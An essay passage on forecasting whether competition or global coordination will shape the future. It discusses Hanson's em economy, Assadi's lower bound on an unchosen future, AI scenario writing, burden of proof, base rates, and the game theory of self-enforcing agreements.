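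A singleton might also break up. Taagepera found that large states typically stayed above half their maximum size for only 130 years, and that this duration did not increase over five millennia. If singletons failed at that rate, one would exist only about a tenth of the time in the long run. The rate may be too high for a singleton, because past empires had outside enemies and a singleton would not. Still, past states give little reason to expect permanence, so Bostrom's case for a lasting singleton rests on future technology.

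### No state has ever ruled the world

The same history can be read as support for the opposite forecast, that competition will continue because it always has. Assadi observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, just as no organism has ever included all other life, and that many groups have competed throughout history. The British Empire came closest by area, with about 27% of the world's land.

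This leaves out that every new size of state was once unprecedented. There is no evidence of any state much larger than 10,000 square kilometres before about 3000 BC. Someone living then could have pointed out that nobody had ever ruled a million. That would have remained true for a long time, but states did eventually grow that large. Assadi also notes that for most of history people lacked the technology to govern the world, so their failure to do it is little evidence of what people with that technology will do.

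The long record of states growing larger is weaker evidence about the final step, a merger into a single world state, than about the steps before it. Each earlier merger removed some rivals and left others, and competition with those others encouraged the next merger. The final merger would leave no rivals, so it would end the process that produced all the earlier ones.

Even if the trend continues, it would probably be too slow to affect Hanson's forecast. He expects ems within about a century, and every extrapolation except Naroll's puts a world state later than that. Taagepera and Nemčok consider a world state highly unlikely much before the year 3000. A forecaster could accept Bostrom's hypothesis and still assume that nobody will coordinate the world when ems arrive.

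### A lead large enough to skip the trend

A decisive technological lead could produce a singleton much sooner. Assadi gives the example of Britain, whose share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% during the industrial revolution. A similar acceleration today might raise the share of a country that already has 15%, roughly the position of China or the United States, to around 95%.

Hanson's own growth forecast makes this more plausible. In the earlier example, the holdout's economy doubles every month, which would give it about 95% of the world's output after a year. Bans elsewhere would have failed by then, as Hanson argues, but a state that far ahead might also be able to impose rules on everyone else. Faster growth from ems would strengthen both arguments.

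The lead might not last long enough to use. Assadi notes that several countries could speed up at about the same time, leaving none of them far ahead. Nuclear weapons might also protect the countries that fell behind. And if one state did win, wages would stay high only if it chose to limit the copying of ems, which it might see no reason to do after taking over the world by copying them without limit.

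## The case for having no default

There is little evidence about whether very fast growth would unite the world or keep it divided. A forecaster can therefore give competition and coordination each a probability instead of presuming either. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi shows how to do this. He doesn't recommend a particular estimate, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule out a future that nobody chose.

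### What counts as choosing

A future is evolutionary in Assadi's sense if it has a large and lasting difference from what the most powerful actors would have chosen before the competition began. A compromise those actors might have agreed on still counts as a choice, even if it left everyone a little unhappy. So does a market or an election that somebody set up on purpose.

If a world government deliberately allowed unlimited copying of ems, Hanson's forecast could come true in a chosen future rather than an evolutionary one. The probability that Hanson is right is therefore not quite the same as the probability of an evolutionary future.

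The comparison also covers what people wanted beforehand. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says that the inhabitants of almost any future will probably find it reasonable. For example, ems descended from people who loved work might be happy with twelve-hour days. He asks whether anyone earlier had chosen to create such workers, and leaves open whether the result would be good or bad.

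### How farming spread

Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farmers get more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers, so their communities grow larger and tend to win fights over land. Suppose a valley can feed 50 hunter-gatherers or 500 farmers. Even if a poor diet made each farmer only half as good in a fight, the farmers would be as strong as 250 hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, until nearly everyone farmed.

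Early farmers were also more malnourished and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because no one decided on it. A band that refused to farm could not stop its neighbours from farming.

Nobody knows how many hunter-gatherers would have preferred to keep their old life. Assadi told Hear This Idea that no memoirs survive from people who became farmers reluctantly, and he offers the story only as a plausible account of the transition. Genetic evidence from Europe is consistent with farming spreading partly because farmers moved and multiplied, but it can't show what people preferred. The case does show that competition could change how almost everyone lived without anyone planning it, at a time when global coordination was impossible.

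### Three ways to escape competition

Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination among separate actors or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent an evolutionary future.

On world government, he adds a warning about the trend that Bostrom relies on. Someone in AD 600 who wondered whether one state would ever rule both the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered Persia and Byzantium, the region's two great powers. Within little more than a century, a new religion had produced a state that ruled both areas. A world government might likewise come from a movement that doesn't exist yet. This is a reason not to put the probability very close to zero, but it doesn't show how far above zero the probability should be.

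Assadi takes an example of coordination without a government from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots, far enough apart that nobody spoiled a neighbour's catch. They drew lots for starting places and moved along by one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers policed the system themselves, which was easier because a cheat would probably have met the person whose turn it was, whereas an owner could secretly copy ems without meeting anyone.

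A group with a strong defence does not need agreement from others to keep its way of life. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean went on hunting and gathering long after farmers had taken over the good land on the continents. The sea protected them for as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them.

The expansion of the universe might one day offer similar protection. In tens of billions of years, it will separate groups of galaxies so far that nothing in one can affect another. People with unusual values could compete as hard as everyone else until this separation made them safe, and then live as they liked. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, discusses a similar argument by the researcher Paul Christiano. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves, so competition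 need not eliminate the altruist. Tomasik finds this plausible but expects altruists to remain a minority, since companies and states can plan ahead too.

The group would have to give up consumption now for the sake of a very distant future, and Assadi isn't sure that people would. Competition can also change what people value, so a group that had competed for a million years might no longer want what it had been saving for. This protection would also come far too late for ems on Earth, who would need some nearer equivalent of the sea, such as weapons that make invasion hopeless.

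### A lower bound

Assadi turns the three conditions into a calculation. If an evolutionary future is certain once all three fail, its probability must be at least the probability that they all fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

Suppose each of the three conditions fails with probability 0.6, given that the earlier ones have failed. Then all three fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. If each probability is 0.3 instead, the result is 0.027, and if each is 0.9, it is 0.729, so tripling the chance of each failure makes the combined failure 27 times as likely.

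Assadi concludes that only someone with a specific set of very confident beliefs could dismiss the possibility. Whether that is true depends on what "dismiss" means. To bring the bound below 1%, a forecaster needs to be about 78% confident of each condition. That doesn't sound extreme, but it requires being that confident that states will make strong agreements even if they never managed to form a government.

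The probability that all three conditions fail is easy to get wrong, because the failures may have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that people are bad at large-scale cooperation, in which case each condition fails with probability 0.9, or good at it, in which case each fails with probability 0.3. Each condition then has a 0.6 probability of failing overall, and all three fail with probability 0.378. A forecaster who treated the failures as independent would calculate 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 and get only 0.216, because that calculation ignores that each failure is evidence that people are bad at cooperating, which makes the other failures more likely.

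Defence probably follows a different pattern, because strong defences make conquest harder. Defenders are therefore somewhat more likely to have the advantage in a world without a single government, which would lower the combined figure.

Assadi also allows for the chance that humans go extinct, or lose control to AI systems, before competition has its effect. If that chance is 20%, the 0.216 falls to about 0.173.

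### Would competition always win?

The bound depends on the premise that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail. There are at least two ways to avoid one in that case, though Assadi finds it difficult to see how.

One possibility is that competition might be too weak to matter. The world has no global government, and many states could not hold off a determined attack, yet people restrict nuclear power, have few children, and do many other things that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Tomasik calls this an "age of spandrels" because much of what happens now is a by-product of human tastes that evolved for other reasons.

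Assadi doubts that this will last. If the laws of nature limit how efficiently anyone can grow food or run a computer, growth in output must eventually slow, and population could then catch up and bring incomes back down. Rapid technological change also protects inefficient habits, because the most competitive way to run a society may be out of date before it spreads. Once technology stops changing, selection has time to remove those habits. These are good reasons to expect stronger competition in the very long run, but they are weak evidence about the next hundred years. Ems are an exception, because their numbers could catch up with output while technology was still improving.

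Competition might also lead somewhere that people would have chosen anyway. Nobody planned the industrial revolution, but it eventually made most people richer and longer-lived, and many peasants in 1700 would surely have accepted that. The written definition depends on what people would have chosen, so a lucky outcome like this would not count as evolutionary, and the premise could fail. Assadi told Hear This Idea that he cares mainly about whether choice was possible, and less about whether people would have chosen the result. The premise is much more likely to hold on that reading, but a forecaster who accepts it learns less about what the future will be like.

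### Having a choice and using it

A forecaster also has to allow for evolutionary futures in which one of the conditions does hold. Assadi notes that a world government would make choice possible without guaranteeing it. The government might form only after competition had changed what its founders wanted. It might not understand the long-run effects of its decisions. Even if it lasted a million years before breaking up, that would be a tiny part of the time the Earth will support life.

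Suppose, for illustration, that an evolutionary future has an 80% chance if all three conditions fail and a 10% chance if at least one holds.

| Chance that each condition fails | Chance that all three fail | Chance of an evolutionary future |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7% | 12% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 25% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 61% |

In the top row, about four-fifths of the risk comes from worlds that had the means to choose but did not use them successfully. So someone who thinks coordination is likely should worry less about whether it will happen and more about what people will do with it. In the bottom row, the result is lower than Assadi's bound because competition no longer has to win every time.

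The period also matters, because Assadi's question covers the whole future, while Hanson's forecast covers a short era beginning within about a century. Suppose that by then there is a 5% chance of a world government, a 20% chance of a strong agreement on copying if there is no government, and a 10% chance of a sufficient defence if there is neither. The chance that none of these happens is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 68%. A forecaster with no default could therefore still expect competition among ems, while thinking it quite likely that the more distant future will be chosen.

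None of these numbers comes from data, and Tomasik gives a reason to distrust the arguments that might produce them. He considers it unclear whether Darwinian competition or a single governing structure will shape the future. Groups have often merged into larger ones, but markets and political contests continue inside every nation. Because it is often easy to construct convincing arguments for contradictory conclusions, he is wary of any theory that predicts a dramatic change. He starts from how altruistic powerful people are now when predicting how altruistic they will be. The same approach to coordination would start from rival states whose citizens have a good deal of freedom to ignore competition, which is also a default, though a milder one than Hanson's.

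### Writing more than one future

Some recent forecasters have written out several futures in detail instead of giving a probability. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrival of AI systems that outperform humans, and has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending that start from roughly the same premises. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to predict accurately and did not recommend either ending.

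Several of them then set out to describe a coordinated future. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. AI research becomes public, so each country can see what the others are doing, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox note in a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo that the plan has no single global regulator. In Assadi's terms, it relies on strong coordination without a world government.

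The scenario is a recommendation that its authors do not expect governments to adopt, but they present what happens after adoption as a prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander calls it a wish list and explains that the United States makes only good choices in it, while everyone else behaves naturally, even if that means trying to wreck the plan. This lets a forecaster study whether an agreement would hold without first deciding how likely anyone is to sign it.

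The method can expose weaknesses that a general argument for coordination would hide. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of further work by one of the scenario's authors, mentions an objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. The plan restricts companies' research but lets them keep building computers, all of which they could quickly turn to the forbidden research if the agreement broke down. Larsen suggests limiting the computers themselves, which would also be easier to enforce. Rodriguez and Cox report that even if the plan goes ahead, its authors see about a 15% chance of catastrophe.

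The authors have also estimated how likely their chosen branch is. According to Timewell, a Japanese business site, they give it a 3 to 15% chance, and a full-speed race 25 to 50%. Rodriguez and Cox report 5 to 20% for this plan "or something like it", which is a broader category. On either figure, the authors think the most carefully described coordinated future probably won't happen.

### The cost of keeping every branch

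The number of separate futures grows quickly as a forecast considers more questions. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, built five scenarios by varying only how fast AI improves and whether one actor or several control it. Each scenario can go two ways, which makes ten endings. One more yes-or-no question would make twenty. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* scores each of its scenarios on six scales, including cooperation. Using a scale allows for partial cooperation, but makes it harder to work out exactly what people in each scenario would do.

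Averaging the branches doesn't help much. In the earlier example, ems earn about 2 an hour without a limit on copying and 7 with one. If the limit has a 30% chance, the expected wage is 3.50, but ems don't earn 3.50 in either future. A forecaster who used that wage to predict their homes, families and working hours would describe a society that nobody expects. Forecasters have to work out the details separately for each branch, and *The Age of Em* is a whole book about just one.

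Forecasters can save effort by staying general, but Larsen points out that plans meant to fit many possible futures are hard to assess, because nobody has worked through the trade-offs in any of those futures. Such plans may also contain contradictions that only a concrete story would reveal. He would like to see many competing scenarios, though writing them would be a lot of work, since *AI 2040* took up most of the AI Futures Project's time for a year.

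A forecaster with no default still has to pick a branch to write first, and may never get to the others. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they wrote *AI 2027* without a particular ending in mind. They reached the race ending first and later added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

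## What a baseline is for and who has to prove what

Using a competitive future as the baseline can mean three things. It can be a prediction that competition is the most likely outcome. It can be a reference point for measuring what a law or treaty would change. Or it can be a rule of debate, under which people who expect global coordination have to give reasons and people who expect competition do not. Writers often switch between these meanings, and an argument for one may not support the others.

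### Measuring a policy without predicting it

In an online discussion, a critic told Hanson that he would accept almost any other change to avoid a Malthusian future. Hanson replied that he was mainly trying to predict what would happen with little regulation, since that is the standard basis for working out what a regulation would do.

A town can assess what a flood wall is worth in the same way, by calculating how far the river would rise without one. The calculation is just as useful if the town has already voted to build the wall, which makes a future without it very unlikely.

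The same goes for limits on copying. In the earlier example, each thousand copies lowers the wage by 1 until it reaches the running cost of 2.

| Worldwide limit on copies | Wage | Difference from no limit | Difference from a limit of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | −5 |
| 8,000 | 3 | +1 | −4 |
| 6,000 | 5 | +3 | −2 |
| 4,000 | 7 | +5 | 0 |

The comparison doesn't depend on how likely a limit is. It doesn't have to start from competition either, because a limit of 6,000 yields 2 more than a limit of 8,000 in both columns. Starting with no limit is convenient mainly because there is only one way to have no limit and thousands of ways to have one. Hanson expects the real future to be stranger than his baseline.

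An unlikely baseline can still mislead when used to measure a policy's effect. Suppose a government subsidises computers, so that owners pay 1 an hour to run a copy instead of 2. Without a limit on copies, owners add about a thousand more and the wage falls to 1. With a limit of 4,000, the wage stays at 7 and the owners keep the subsidy. A forecaster who looked only at the competitive world would conclude that the subsidy makes ems poorer, which would be wrong if a limit existed. For policies like this, the forecaster does need to know how likely a limit is.

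Hanson also seems to have meant more than measurement. In the same exchange he said that people can't choose between very different outcomes, such as a world with uploads and a world without them. At best they might bring the change forward a little or make it more stable. When asked how his analysis could then help anyone, he answered that people with little influence should still think about how to use it. That is sensible, but the claim that they have little influence is a prediction. The habits of economists don't support it, so Hanson has to support it with his other arguments, about holdouts and selection.

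### Who has to argue first

Lawyers have long used rules about who must argue first. Rescher (2006), in *Presumption and the Practices of Tentative Cognition*, defines presuming as accepting something without the information ordinarily needed to establish it. A court presumes that the accused is innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise. Rescher thinks most people accused of crimes probably committed them, but he doesn't see this as a problem. The presumption is justified by what it does for the legal system, so it doesn't have to be right most of the time.

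Different countries can therefore presume different things without disagreeing about any fact. When two relatives die in the same accident and nobody knows who died first, English law presumes that the younger outlived the older, while Polish law presumes that they died together. Each country needed some way to divide the estates, and could choose a rule without discovering anything new about accidents.

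Other presumptions do have evidence behind them. Courts presume that someone missing for seven years is dead, and Rescher notes that experience supports this. So calling competition the presumption leaves open whether it resembles this rule, which is usually right, or the presumption of innocence, which may usually be wrong.

The confusion between presumption and probability is old. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) begins with Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop whose rhetoric textbook brought the idea of presumption into the general study of argument. Whately warned readers not to mistake a presumption for "a preponderance of probability". He used the term to mean only that a claim stands until somebody gives a good enough reason against it.

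Whately thought there was a presumption against every change, so anyone who wants to alter an institution has to argue for it. But he also thought every restriction is an evil in itself, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to keep one. These two presumptions conflict for ems. A worldwide ban on copying them would prevent an enormous change, so the first presumption favours the ban, but it would also be an enormous restriction, so the second favours letting owners copy them. Godden and Walton complain that Whately offers little besides common sense for deciding which presumption is stronger, and we have little common sense about ems to rely on.

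Alfred Sidgwick, who published a book on fallacies in 1884, raised the more basic difficulty that ordinary arguments have no judge to enforce a burden of proof. A court can impose one because it has the authority to rule against a party who fails to meet it. In an ordinary argument, Sidgwick wrote, the only penalty for putting the burden on the wrong side is that a claim goes untested and the audience remains unconvinced.

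No judge decides which forecaster has the burden of proof. Hanson can ask Hughes to show how rival states would come to enforce the same law, and Hughes can ask Hanson to show that they wouldn't. If both fail, the reader has learned nothing about which future is more likely. Giving Hughes the burden of proof would then let Hanson win the debate, but it wouldn't make a competitive world more likely.

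Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, describes a presumption as a way for two people to continue a discussion when proving every premise would take too long. The person who proposes the presumption has to show that it is useful. The other person may reject it at once, but if they accept it, they must let it stand long enough for the proposer to use it. Either person can overturn it later by giving a good reason.

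It is fair to grant this assumption while reading *The Age of Em*, because a reader who kept objecting that governments might forbid what the book describes would never find out what an em city could be like. But anyone who then uses the book's wage forecast to argue about what will actually happen has to supply evidence that the assumption is true.

### Counting past cases

One kind of evidence is a base rate. The forecaster chooses a reference class of similar past cases and counts how often the outcome occurred. With few cases, the raw share can mislead, since two failures in two attempts would suggest that success is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, and after s successes in n cases it gives

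P(success next time) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule works as though the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure. With no cases at all, it gives 50%.

Suppose people have tried ten times to restrict some profitable activity worldwide, and that two attempts succeeded completely, three succeeded in part and five failed. The estimated success rate depends heavily on what the forecaster counts as a success.

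| How the forecaster counts | Successes | Cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only complete successes | 2 | 10 | 25% |
| Partial successes as successes | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Only complete successes, with the five failures merged into one | 2 | 6 | 37.5% |
| Only complete successes, plus 20 activities that nobody tried to restrict | 2 | 30 | 9% |

The historical facts are the same in the first two rows. Suppose each partial success covered 90% of the world economy. If Hanson is right that a small holdout could double its output every month, such an agreement would fail to keep em wages up, and the forecaster should count it as a failure. If Caplan is right that growth would be much slower, the agreement might hold for decades and so count as a success. The forecaster has to decide who is right about growth before counting, so the count can't serve as an independent check on Hanson's forecast.

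Unlike the others, the last row estimates how often a restriction appears whether or not anyone tries for one. The first row estimates how often serious attempts succeed, so a forecaster who uses its 25% also needs the chance of a serious attempt. If that chance is 60%, the chance of a successful restriction is 15%.

The third row is about independence. Laplace's rule treats the cases like separate tosses of the same coin, but they all come from the same planet's history. The same few powerful states take part in most large agreements, diplomats copy earlier treaties, and a single war can end several agreements at once. If all five failures happened because the same two powers were enemies, they are little more evidence than one failure would be. Successes can also share a cause. If one of the two complete successes happened only because negotiators copied the other, counting them as one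 gives (1 + 1) / (9 + 2) under Laplace's rule, or about 18%.

Even ten independent cases would leave the success rate very uncertain. Under the rule's assumptions, if two of the ten succeeded, there would be a 90% chance that the true rate was between 8% and 47%. Cases that share causes provide less information than the same number of independent cases, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

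### Which cases are similar

The forecaster also had to decide that these ten cases belonged together. A limit on copying ems would resemble a labour law because it raises wages, arms control because a country that cheated could become much stronger than the rest, and a cartel because it restricts supply. It would also resemble a ban on a new technology. Each of these classes may have a different success rate.

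Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) says it arises when one can classify an event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. He argues that all the main accounts of probability face a version of the problem, including the view that a probability is a personal degree of belief, though many people think it affects only those who define probability as frequency. A forecaster who reports a belief of 25% still has to explain why those cases should guide it and others should not.

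Statistics can help when there are many predictions to make. An insurer with a million drivers can classify them by age, car and town, check which groupings predict accidents, and correct its mistakes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* defends this use of statistical tools but argues that they can't solve the problem for an individual case. The arrival of ems would be an individual case, with no later arrivals that forecasters could use to correct their mistakes.

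This matters because people trust base rates and can extend that trust to weaker arguments that go by a similar name. Forecasters often say that they are taking the "outside view", which originally meant setting aside the details of a case and looking at statistics for similar ones. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists other things that people had used the phrase for, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds strange. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method instead, for example using "analogy" for a comparison with fewer cases or weaker similarities than a proper reference class requires.

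One reader replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful term, and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his own advice. Either approach would help with the arguments about competition. Hanson's observation that new technology appears wherever someone wants it enough is a generalisation not backed by a count of cases. His comparison of ems with the arrival of farming and industry is an analogy based on very few cases, and another of Kokotajlo's readers thought that calling it the outside view overstated its strength. The holdout argument is a model of how growth would work. All three arguments have some value, but less support than a well-chosen set of several hundred cases would give them.

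Kokotajlo also quotes someone who thought forecasters must use the outside view for the arrival of human-level AI because nobody has ever seen it happen. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, since past frequencies are most useful when an event has happened many times. The same objection applies to ems, since nobody has seen them arrive either.

### Five thousand years without a world government

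The most obvious base rate seems to favour competition, because no world government has ever existed. For an event that has not happened in n years, Laplace's rule puts the chance that it happens within the next m years at

m / (n + m + 1)

The first sizeable states are about 5,000 years old. Counting from then, the chance of a world government in the next century is 100/5,101, or about 2%. But a forecaster could reasonably count only the years in which a government could send orders across an ocean quickly. The first lasting telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic in 1866, 160 years ago, and counting from then gives 100/261, or about 38%.

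Neither number is a good forecast. The second is high largely because the rule starts from an even chance, and 160 years is too short a record to move the estimate far from that. But the difference between the two shows how much the estimate depends on Assadi's point that for most of history nobody had the means to govern the world.

Walton's examples help explain when absence is good evidence. Historians have searched Roman tombstones and accounts of military campaigns and found no record of a soldier being decorated after his death. If the Romans had given such decorations, a record would probably have turned up, so its absence is good reason to think they didn't. Walton also imagines a hiker who has been missing for a month, without news, in mountains so cold that nobody has ever survived there for a week. The searchers have real evidence that the hiker is dead and don't have to rely on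 a legal presumption.

In both examples, the observation would be surprising if the conclusion were false. But the lack of a world government in AD 1000 isn't surprising on any theory. We would expect it equally whether people can never unite the world or can do so only with fast communication. The mountain record would likewise be much weaker evidence about a hiker who carried a heated shelter and a month's food.

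The failure of the campaign for a world state after 1945 is better evidence, because its supporters had aircraft, telephones and a strong motive. But it is only one case, and nobody then had the surveillance that Bostrom expects future governments to have. New conditions might also make a world government harder to build, as nuclear weapons perhaps already have. We can't tell from the long absence of a world government which effect will be larger.

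### Competition needs courts

A competitive market also depends on cooperation. Investors who lend money for new copies need courts to make borrowers repay, and owners need police to protect their computers. Hanson's ems live under a good deal of law, since he expects clans to be legally liable for what their members do. He also suggests that retired ems and humans could keep their property by relying on the same institutions that powerful ems use to keep the peace among themselves. Someone could therefore object that a forecast with no coordination should predict theft and war, rather than a market in which the wage settles at 2.

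The best reply is that markets need only local enforcement. A country that protects property attracts investment, so it gains even if its neighbours don't do the same. Merchants traded across the Indian Ocean for centuries, though no government ruled all its shores. A worldwide limit on copying is different, because a country that enforces it alone bears the cost while others take the profit.

The two tasks also require very different numbers of countries to succeed. Suppose there are 100 countries, and each has a 90% chance of enforcing contracts well. An em economy could begin in any one that does, and the chance that all 100 fail is negligible. If each also has a 90% chance of enforcing a limit on copying, the chance that all 100 do so is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. That figure is far too pessimistic, since countries influence one another and large ones can put pressure on small ones.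 But the example shows why working courts in some places are a much weaker assumption than a working limit everywhere.

Contracts are also easier to enforce because the person harmed by a breach has a reason to report it. A lender who doesn't get paid goes to court, just as the victim of a theft calls the police. But if a man secretly runs 10,000 willing copies of himself, nobody involved has a reason to report him.

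The reply works less well for the ems themselves, because a thief can copy them. Hanson expects ems to fear "mind theft", the theft of a copy of their mental state, more than the death of any one copy. He also regards mind theft as a threat to the economic order. A thief could copy a skilled lawyer in a country with good courts and run the copy in a country that didn't check where ems came from. States would have to cooperate to stop this, but each could profit by staying out. Protecting ownership of ems might therefore require some of the global coordination that Hanson assumes is missing.

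If that protection failed, em wages would probably still be low, because thieves would also add copies, without the original's consent. But investors would have less reason to pay for years of training if anyone could steal the result, and clans would find it harder to bargain over their members' work. The prediction of low wages is therefore more robust than the predictions about how ems would live and organise.

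Low wages also depend on owners not acting together. In the earlier example, one owner who controlled every copy would stop at 4,500 and keep the wage at 6.50. Today many governments forbid firms to fix prices. Without such laws, competition would last only if owners failed to coordinate on their own.

Hanson therefore assumes a particular political arrangement in which states keep order at home and mostly avoid destroying one another, but can't agree to limit copying. The present world is roughly like that, which is some reason to expect the arrangement to last a while. But his assumption is no more neutral than Hughes's assumption that democracies would agree on labour laws for uploads, and both need evidence.

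### The cost of being wrong

People sometimes have to act before that evidence exists. Walton describes a pilot who told passengers to fasten their seat belts although he had no evidence of further turbulence. He acted as though there would be turbulence, without thinking it likely, because wearing a belt unnecessarily is a small inconvenience, while going without one in turbulence could get someone hurt.

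Walton suggests that weighing consequences against probabilities might have favoured saying nothing, and that the burden of proof shifts the decision towards safety. Appealing to the burden of proof seems unnecessary, because a calculation that gave injuries their proper weight would already include that shift.

The same reasoning applies to people who live on wages. Suppose that buying shares in case ems arrive costs a family 1, and that having none when wages collapse costs it 10. Buying is worthwhile if the chance of collapse is above 10%, even if the family thinks the world will probably agree on a limit. A family that treated coordination as the default and bought nothing would take a large risk to save a small amount. Likewise, a government that relied on a limit might have no tax on ems ready if the limit failed.

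Wrongly assuming competition can also do harm, because people may not attempt coordination that would have worked. In the earlier example, owners together make 20,000 an hour with a limit of 4,000 copies and nothing without one. An attempt to agree on that limit with a 30% chance of success would be worth up to 6,000 an hour to them, even though it would most likely fail. Owners who treated failure as certain would not try, and would give up that expected gain.

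People can use different defaults for different decisions, as when a family buys shares while its government negotiates for a limit. It is harder to tell which default is safer for a government that is deciding whether to ban copying at home. The pilot's announcement had no effect on the weather, but forecasts can affect what governments do. A ban helps a country's workers only if other countries also have one. If every government expects the others to allow copying, each may allow it for that reason, even if all of them would have kept a ban had they expected the others to do the same.

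## When rivals can keep an agreement without an enforcer

A government that expected every other country to ban copying might still gain by allowing it, and no court could stop it. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN food agency FAO, the economist Scott Barrett (1995) notes that an injured country can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or to bear a punishment. A treaty therefore has to be a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party prefers to keep even though no higher authority can compel it to. A cartel also has to be self-enforcing wherever the law forbids price-fixing, because its members can't sue one another for cheating. Economists use much the same theory for treaties and cartels.

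### How patient the rivals must be

In the earlier table, two owners each ran 2,000 or 3,000 copies, and in a single round each did better by expanding. If they face the same choice every year, each can hold back until one of them expands, then expand every year after that. Slantchev (2004) calls this strategy grim trigger in the lecture notes *Game Theory*.

As before, T is the payoff for expanding alone, R the payoff when both hold back, and P the payoff when both expand. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. Holding back for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − δ). Expanding brings T now and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

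δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

For the two owners, this is (12 − 10)/(12 − 9), or about 0.67. If δ depends only on the annual interest rate r, it equals 1/(1 + r), so the owners could keep the agreement at any rate up to 50%.

The agreement can hold only if the owners do not know when the game will end. If they know which year is the last, both will expand in that year because neither has future cooperation to lose. Neither then has a reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

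Larger groups of sellers need more patience. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, consider n equal firms that sell the same product and set prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the rest takes the whole market for one round, so T is the entire profit, R is 1/n of it and P is zero. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. The equivalent limit on the interest rate falls from 100% a round to 11% and then 1%. If the firms are unequal, the smallest has the most to gain by cheating, and one with 5% of the market needs a discount factor of at least 0.95.

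For Hanson's thousand clans, the interest rate would have to be below about 0.1% a round, where a round is the time a cheat has before the others respond. If the clans saw one another's prices every day, the limit would be about 0.1% a day, or 44% a year. So a large number of sellers need not prevent an agreement if they can watch one another closely.

### Seeing cheats, punishing them and keeping others out

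Slow detection can ruin even a small agreement. At 5% interest, the two owners' agreement would fail if an expansion stayed hidden for more than about eight years. If money doubled every month, as it might in Hanson's economy, they would have to notice the expansion within about two and a half weeks. Inspectors who were fast ems would experience that as almost fifty years. The owners would also have more time if the profits from holding back grew as fast as everything else.

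Some cheating may go undetected. If each owner notices only one expansion in ten, the discount factor they need to keep the agreement rises from 0.67 to 0.95. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, reaches a similar result for climate treaties, where worse monitoring reduces how much a treaty can require of its members.

The punishment must also be large enough. A cheating owner gains 2 in the first year and loses 1 in each year of retaliation, so a two-year punishment could never deter cheating. A three-year punishment could, but only if the owner's discount factor is at least 0.81.

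New entrants weaken the threat, because they take away profits whether or not anyone has cheated. Suppose the owners' discount factor is 0.95, but each year there is a 30% chance that newcomers will bring the agreement down anyway. The owners then behave as though their discount factor were 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, which is just too low to sustain the agreement. Anyone who could buy hardware and a copy of a skilled worker could enter the em labour market, so owners would probably need states to keep newcomers out.

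Rivals can meet the condition and still not cooperate. If each owner expects the other to expand every year, expanding every year is also a stable outcome. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory gives little guidance on which outcome an industry will reach. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) report that the conditions that should help collusion don't reliably predict where cartels occur, though the cartels that authorities catch may be an unusual sample. The condition is more useful for identifying agreements that would fail than for predicting which ones people will make.

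### Threats that nobody would carry out

The formula also assumes that the others will carry out the punishment. An essay on the blog Nintil discusses an example from Scott Alexander in which a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but pollution from each unfiltered farm costs every farm $1, so without filters nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms use one, each earns $700, but a single farm that switches its filter off earns $999.

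Nintil argues that people mostly meet such dilemmas repeatedly and can solve them if they are smart enough. The formula seems to support this, since (999 − 700)/(999 − 0) is only about 0.3. Even quite impatient farmers would keep their filters on if a single case of cheating ended the pact permanently. But one farmer's cheating costs each of the others $1 a month, and ending the pact would cost each of them the remaining $699. They would surely rather tolerate the cheating, and a farmer who foresaw this would switch off the filter.

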